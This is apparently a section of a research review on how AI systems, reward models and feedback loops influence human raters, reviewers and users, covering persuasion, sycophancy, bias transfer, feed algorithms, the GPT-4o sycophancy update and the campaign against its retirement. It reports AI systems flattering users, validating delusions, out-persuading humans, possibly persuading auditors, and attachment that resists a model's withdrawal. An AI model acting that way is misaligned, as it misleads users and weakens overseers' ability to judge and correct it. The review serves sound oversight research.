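Wu treats this as a serious blind spot, but part of the gap follows from the mathematics. Suppose people prefer one reply over another 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred reply's score leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, that reply wins only about 77% of the recorded comparisons and its lead drops to 1.2 points, but it still ranks first. A smaller lead therefore does not by itself mean that the reward model has learned the wrong order, and we should not expect ranking accuracy to fall as fast as the lead.

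A further test does show some practical harm. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, let each reward model choose the best, and scored the choice with the model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as the share of wrong labels rose. At 50% it was no better than picking at random, which is unsurprising because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which reply people preferred. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% wrong labels, gave higher scores as it had more replies to choose from. This should worry developers, because that model's own scores would suggest steady progress. It also tended to rank replies by length.

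Errors do more damage when they fall on close decisions. Reversing 30% of labels among the pairs hardest to rank almost eliminated the signal, while the same number of errors among easy pairs left it largely intact. If raters are more easily influenced when they are undecided, tests with random errors understate the risk. The finding that weak preferences are easier to reverse comes from tests on language models, and Wu did not have enough evidence from people to establish that it holds for them too.

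### Model judges under pressure

Developers who distrust human raters can use language models instead. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers on 200 pairs of replies each. The model first chose one reply from a pair and explained its choice. In one condition, the next message calmly referred to the other reply as the model's choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

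In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said, without giving an argument, that the other reply was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. Because of a coding error, two of the 15 models did not receive the message as intended. Among the other 13, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of cases.

The models also relied partly on having the text available to remember their choice. When Wu had them state their first choice without reasons, four became significantly worse at noticing a false account of it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Six models still noticed it almost every time.

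None of the fifteen models is a leading model today, and stronger ones may resist better. A model that changes its verdict may be following what it interprets as an instruction rather than losing the ability to judge. In an automated rating system, nobody normally argues with the judge after each verdict. The weakness matters more where the system under review can address its judge, for instance by including an appeal in its answer, which Wu did not test.

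### The wording of the question

The way a developer asks for a rating can also change it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately steered raters to improve the data. A training algorithm has to assume a rule for how people choose based on what they value, and if raters use a different rule, the algorithm learns the wrong thing from their choices.

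The experiments used a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin and earning 50 for reaching its goal. A rater compares two short stretches of driving and can favor the one that collects more points, a rule called partial return, or the one with better decisions, a rule called regret. The two rules can lead to different choices because a vehicle may pick up a few coins while driving away from the goal. The researchers taught everyone the scoring beforehand, so the experiments changed how people expressed a preference, not what they had reason to value.

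In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed each stretch's partial return or its regret. Nobody told the raters to use these figures, but their choices moved clearly towards the rule that matched the figure they saw. In practice a developer would not have the figures, because they depend on the scores the algorithm is trying to learn, so the researchers also trained groups of ten people to apply one of the rules. The training worked within the same game. In a new game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not, possibly because calculating regret was too tiring.

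The simplest method was to change the question. Control raters saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This wording moved choices significantly towards the partial return rule. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to encourage a third rule instead moved choices significantly towards the regret rule.

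Each of these groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also compared individual ratings, even though one person's ratings tend to be similar, so the significant results are less secure than they appear. The large effect of displaying the figures is more convincing. It suggests that a dashboard showing an AI system's own summary or confidence score beside each output could influence approvals in the same way, although the researchers did not test one.

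When people conformed more closely, the algorithm usually learned better rewards, but training people in partial return made the result worse in the original game. A developer who steers raters, even for good technical reasons, decides what their approval will mean. Raters may make similar decisions themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overrode their own judgments because they knew their answers would train a system and wanted it to learn certain norms.

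### AI systems against expert persuaders

These experiments mostly used small models or no persuasive system at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with human persuaders who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

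In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows the change in agreement relative to people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | Additional effect of AI |
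|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their small improvement was not statistically significant.

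The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

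Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had a similar problem with invented statistics. If people reward the volume of information without being able to check it, that may help explain the length bias that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

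In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour, by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later. But even a short-lived effect can matter when a reviewer is approving an action, because the reviewer only has to stay persuaded until the action has gone through.

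The people in these conversations were not grading AI outputs. They were forming views on policy questions, which have no answer key, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them. Someone reviewing an AI's claim about an invoice can check it against the invoice. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but their experiments do not measure how well an auditor would resist. The experiments do make it harder to argue that training and motivation are enough to resist persuasion, since the people talking with the AI systems were among the best debaters in the world and still could not match them.

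### Whether critiques and debate help the judge

One possible response is to give human judges AI assistance. A model can critique an answer by pointing out its flaws before the person decides, or two models can debate by arguing for opposing answers. Either method might have exposed some of the errors that Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed, because a model could check the passage for a statistic that the answer had invented, or write a harder test for a program.

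Wen and colleagues cite three studies of debate, with mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. On critiques, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that language models help people catch bugs in code written by other language models.

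Wen and colleagues object that most research on assistance, except Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques, does not test it on subtle, misleading errors. Assistance may help with ordinary mistakes but still fail on answers that training has made convincing. The critic may also be wrong, and a persuasive critique could then lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that debate also needs strict length limits, equal for both sides. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a judge may side with whichever debater makes more of them. Equal limits would remove that advantage and give the judge fewer claims to check. A debater who is right still has to show that the opponent's claims are false in a way the judge can verify, which is easier with a passage or a program than with a forecast or a policy question. The most useful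 next experiment would repeat Wen and colleagues' study with the bugs corrected and give half of the evaluators a critic or an opposing debater. It would then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

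## Experiments on judgment after contact with AI

Contact with an AI system can change how a reviewer judges later cases, including ones for which she has not seen the system's answer, as well as causing errors on a single output. Because this change stays with the person, it is closer to the effect of a brain stimulator, although the researchers who study it do not make that comparison. To detect it, they have to measure people's own judgments during or after contact with a system and compare them with judgments made without it.

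### Learning a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) started from a small error people make on their own. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled about 65% of new groups as more sad.

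The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because the more common label is always the best guess when the faces do not predict the label.

Another 50 people first judged groups of faces without the classifier and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups with the classifier. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers matter most, because people could not have copied them from the classifier, and on average 56.3% of these were "more sad". The effect size d, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of individual scores,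 was 0.84, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

Additional groups of 50 saw other people's answers instead, or were misled about whose answers they were seeing. The table shows how often participants' initial answers were "more sad" in the first and last 50 trials.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% |
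| AI | Another person | 50.5% → 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant change |

Both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI added to the drift. The human answers were less biased than the classifier's (about 55% of the human answers were "more sad"), so the experiment does not show that people would resist a colleague as biased as the classifier.

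Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop in which small errors snowball. However, they tested only one pass, from one group of people to the classifier and then to a second group. They did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, which a developer who trains on approvals would do.

The result also suggests that recording a judgment before seeing an AI system's answer may not be enough to prevent its influence. An insurer might ask its reviewers to do this before they open the assistant's report, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. But Glickman and Sharot's participants recorded their judgments first in every trial and still drifted, because they had seen the classifier's answers to earlier cases.

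In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots moved from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in varying order: one was always correct, one made random errors, and one gave estimates that were about 25 points too high on average. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. This bias was small relative to the algorithm's, but it averaged 5 points in a follow-up with 50 people who used the biased algorithm for longer. Working with the correct algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

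In a third experiment, with 100 people, Glickman and Sharot measured judgments after exposure to AI-generated images had ended. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Before and after seeing these pictures, participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

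Glickman and Sharot say that further research is needed on how long such changes last. The dots experiment weakly suggests that they may fade. When people worked with the correct or the randomly wrong algorithm, their average bias did not differ significantly from their bias when working alone, even though many had already worked with the biased algorithm. But the researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and practice with a different algorithm may have overwritten the bias.

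### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied a matter of opinion, unlike the experiments with faces and dots, which had correct answers. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

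People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they did not simply let the assistant write for them. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task also favoured the assistant's side in their writing, so haste does not fully explain the effect.

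In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants changed people's stated opinions less than their writing. The effect sizes for stated opinions were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the opinions in the text. Jakesch and colleagues did not test how long the change lasted, but they describe it as likely to be temporary.

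They also doubt that the assistant persuaded people mainly by argument, because the text leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation: people who write with AI stop retrieving ideas from memory and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ideas it presents. A reviewer who edits an assistant's draft may work in much the same way, so that the assistant determines which considerations come up.

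Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues in the journal *Science Advances* collected these earlier opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who used an assistant that favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of its arguments that other participants read before writing.

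About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted as well. Because they chose to refuse, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused probably started further from its position than the average participant, which makes their shift harder to dismiss as a pre-existing difference.

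In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change. Dolan reports that the study measured only short-term effects.

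### Warnings before and after

The second experiment also tested two warnings. Some participants learned before they began that the assistant was biased, and others learned it right after they finished. According to Dolan, neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the earlier warning to work because similar methods had helped people resist misinformation.

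How much this finding matters depends partly on the content of the warning. Naaman says participants were told that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, which gives a person little to act on. Even someone who knows an assistant is biased has to work out how far her opinion has moved before she can correct for it. The 1,097 participants were also divided among several conditions, so a modest benefit from the warning could have gone undetected.

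Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead researcher, wonders whether a warning works only if it appears beside each biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. The experiments Dolan describes included neither idea.

### Flattery and trust

An assistant that agrees with its users can strengthen opinions they already hold. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conflicts between people. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated their own conduct, their willingness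 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and the AI. The table shows how average ratings differed between people who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones.

| Rating | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
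| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The results for people's own conflicts deserve more weight, because readers of the written dispute only imagined the conduct they were judging. The most worrying finding for oversight is that the flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict but received better ratings, which a developer might use for training.

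Cheng and colleagues had no control group that discussed its conflict without AI or with a neutral chatbot. They instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The groups could therefore have differed because flattery made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Unsurprisingly, people also gave a lower rating to the chatbot that condemned them. The comparison does show that people's judgment of their own conduct depended on which chatbot they had used, and Cheng and colleagues checked that the flattering one approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

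*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. The two experiments in the 2025 version took all their measurements immediately after the AI's reply or the chat, so they do not show whether anyone later apologised.

### When an AI's verdict had little effect

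Contact with an AI does not always change people's decisions. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 91 people which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more dependent children. After ten decisions, a randomly chosen message told each participant that an AI model had found they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. The participants then made the same ten decisions again, and their choices barely changed.

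In a second study with 322 people, Chan and colleagues gave the false assessment before any decisions. A control group, which received no assessment, favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy in 45% of decisions. People whose assessment said that they cared more about life expectancy did so in 56%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Assessments that stressed dependents had no significant effect. When the researchers also asked these participants whether they agreed with the assessment, choices moved slightly in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues conclude that their studies as a whole provide some evidence of influence.

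Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first study were harder to influence because they had formed their own rules during the first ten decisions. If so, experienced reviewers might be harder to influence too. But Glickman and Sharot's participants had judged 150 groups of faces alone before they met the classifier, and they still drifted. A likelier explanation is that the two groups had different kinds of contact with AI. Chan and colleagues gave people one sentence about their values, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants saw 300 answers to particular cases.

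Repeat experiments give the positive findings some support. Glickman and Sharot repeated the dots and Stable Diffusion experiments with similar results, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found an effect of writing assistants when they used new topics and newer models. Both repetitions involved members of the original team, though, so replication by other researchers would add stronger support.

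### Why people's own reports are weak evidence

Most participants did not recognise the influence. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 10% of the people whose opinion the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 34% said it had affected their argument. Among those whose opinion it contradicted, 30% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% said it had affected their argument. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions in the later study called them "reasonable and balanced". Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one.

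Most of the people who denied being influenced may still have been right. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by ten percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer. However, it is impossible to tell from the denials which of them were correct.

The dots experiment is more informative because Glickman and Sharot could compare perceived influence with measured influence. Participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. They seem to have confused how good an algorithm was with how much it had changed their judgments. A reviewer who trusts her assistant's reports might be more likely to say the assistant influenced her when it has improved her judgment than when it has biased her.

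To know whether a system has changed her judgment, a person would have to compare it with the judgment she would have made without the system, which she cannot observe. Her memory of what she thought before is not a reliable substitute. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the experiment what they had thought of social media before the task. Random assignment should have made these answers similar across groups, but they differed by 14% of a standard deviation, apparently because the assistant had also affected how people remembered their earlier opinions.

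Patients with brain stimulators have the same difficulty. Coutinho and colleagues' patient denied his euphoria, and his clinicians learned more by changing the stimulator's settings than by asking him. A control group serves a similar purpose in an experiment, but it shows only the average change. The insurer would still need a record of how its own reviewer judged before to know whether she had changed.

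### From paid sessions to professional review

These experiments are good evidence about cause because researchers in most of them randomly assigned people to different systems or to none. The system's output therefore explains the difference between the groups. A few minutes of contact could be enough to change people's judgment, and the systems had no incentive to influence anyone.

The size of the effect in a professional overseer is much harder to predict. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views and used a strongly biased assistant. Of the complete sentences it suggested, 86% supported its assigned side. Participants were online workers with little at stake, and the task took about six minutes. A claims reviewer has training and is accountable for her decisions. She also eventually learns what some repairs actually cost, which could correct a bias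 she picked up from the assistant.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, whose title states its conclusion, uses a simulated medical diagnosis task, which is closer to professional work. One of its experiments tests whether people who have worked with a biased AI system repeat its errors when they later do the task without it. However, the system was fictitious and the diagnosis was a cover story for a classification task, so the paper does not show how a practising doctor would respond.

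Expertise may protect people less than one would hope. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too much on AI, especially when working just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people similarly regardless of their personality, attitude to AI or use of it. But they measured knowledge of AI by how many models people had heard of, which is a poor measure of skill in checking an AI system's work.

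Professionals also have far more contact with an AI system than any of these participants did. A reviewer may read thousands of reports in a year, and the judgments of Glickman and Sharot's participants were still drifting in the last of six blocks. Whether the effect builds up depends on how quickly it fades. If it lasts an hour, the reviewer may start each morning with her old judgment, but if it lasts several days, she will read more of the AI's reports before it has worn off.

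## What deployed systems have done to users and reviewers

People choose which commercial products to use, what to use them for and for how long, so it is harder to tell whether a product changed its users or attracted people who already differed than it is in a laboratory, where researchers make those choices. Experiments on social media feeds avoid this problem, because researchers can randomly change what real users see and survey their opinions weeks later.

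### Switching a feed algorithm off

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, with users who kept the platforms' default ranking algorithms. Princeton's school of public affairs puts the sample at 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

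The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, however, their political knowledge and attitudes did not differ significantly from the control group's. The attitudes included affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

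Related experiments also found little change in opinion. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, from CITAP, describes one that removed most reshared posts for three months, which reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect their attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on almost 63,000 users. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* studied people who left the platforms altogether and again estimated effects near zero on polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

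Critics doubt that such experiments could have detected the effects people worry about. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that changes to Facebook's ranking moved affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. An effect of nearly 0.03 every month and a half would add up to 1.1 in under five years, but the experiments do not show whether effects accumulate, and the institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media caused much of the rise. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* objects that stable political attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes. It also questions using the chronological feed as a baseline, since a feed of only friends' original posts might have had a very different effect.

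The participants' prior use of the platforms matters more for oversight. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds, so they were already using the platforms, presumably with the default ranking. The experiment therefore measured what happened when they stopped using an algorithm, and any change the algorithm caused when they started using it may have persisted.

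### Switching one on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey covered 4,965 people in the United States.

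The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
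| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on were statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed, while none of the effects of switching it off were significant. On a combined index of political attitudes, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching off moved them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain why switching off failed to reverse the shift. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

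Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts that people followed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they switched it off. At the end of the study, conservative accounts would have made up a larger share of the chronological feed for these people than for those who had stayed on it, by 9 percentage points. This estimate comes from a small subset, since only 599 participants across both starting groups ran the browser extension that recorded their feeds at that point.

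After X's ranking algorithm is switched off, a person still follows the accounts it led her to follow, whereas switching off a brain stimulator stops the current. Gauthier and colleagues do not compare feeds with medical devices, but their explanation suggests that an on/off check can fail because of choices a person made under the algorithm's influence, even if her brain has not changed.

The experiment did not test this sequence directly, because nobody used the algorithm for seven weeks and then gave it up. The two columns of the table describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more often white, and they used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who choose their own feed may also want more control or react differently to what they read.

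The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. The experiment covered one platform over one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing. It is still stronger evidence than the null results from 2020 about what happens when people first use a feed algorithm, because the earlier experiments did not test that. The simulated recommenders got more clicks later by changing their users, but this experiment does not show that X's algorithm benefited from changing anyone's opinions. The shift in opinion may have been a side effect of showing popular posts.

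### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

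Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

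By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. User feedback had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that a developer's approval signals can favour a model that the developer would reject after a closer look. It doesn't show that GPT-4o changed anyone's judgment, since the users who tried the update may always have liked agreeable answers. The explanation also comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which calls it an early assessment. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares versions of the model trained with and without the new reward, so it is unknown how much users' ratings contributed to the problem.

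OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That could discourage flattery that people enjoy at first but later tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' formal models show that optimizing over a longer period can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people. High satisfaction after a year could therefore mean that the advice was good or that the user's standards had changed.

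### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The sycophantic update lasted only a few days, but other versions of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, and some users became very attached to them. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user compared the old model to a friend of the heart and had cried all morning. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers after they objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

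In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas elsewhere. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but this figure understates how many people wanted the model because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

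*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, the attachment itself is a safety concern, because their opposition could make it harder to withdraw a harmful model. The paper treats users' protests as grief at losing a companion rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

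The posts only partly fit that interpretation. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other people had built their work around the model's behavior and objected to losing it without notice, or thought that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. Only 93 posts (6%) expressed both attachment and practical dependence. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 15% and collective action for 11%.

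These counts describe people who posted about the campaign, who are probably more attached or more annoyed than the average user. Nobody recorded what they wanted before they used GPT-4o, so the posts don't show whether the model created their attachment or suited tastes they already had. A business owner who loses a tool overnight also has a good reason to complain. The campaign did help keep the model available for about six more months. But OpenAI was replacing an older product, and it might have resisted the same pressure if it had been withdrawing a dangerous one.

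### Conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of harmful influence. It defines a person as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. They rated that potential as severe when, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user systematically handed over moral judgments to it.

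Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

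Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these last two figures a likely lower bound, because people who follow bad advice may never notice or may not return to the chat to say so.

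The rates differed widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The low rate for software development is only partly reassuring about programmers who supervise coding agents, because Sharma and colleagues do not count a loss of skill as disempowerment unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A programmer who was forgetting how to find errors could therefore have hundreds of conversations that raised no concern.

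When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it more often validated what they already suspected than invented something new. In some conversations, it told people that coincidences and technical glitches proved others were watching them, and they responded with more elaborate theories. Other users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to partners and relatives, sent them, and then felt that "it wasn't me".

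Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm and across topics.

Users' ratings of conversations that seemed to have harmed them depended on the kind of harm. People who had acted against their values gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. People who had adopted distorted beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. A developer who trained on these ratings would get a useful warning about the first group but would treat the second group's conversations as successful.

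The ratings do not prove that users preferred the harmful parts. A rating covers a whole conversation, which may have contained useful advice, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not. Laboratory studies of sycophancy are better evidence that flattery itself raises ratings, because they compared flattering and critical replies directly.

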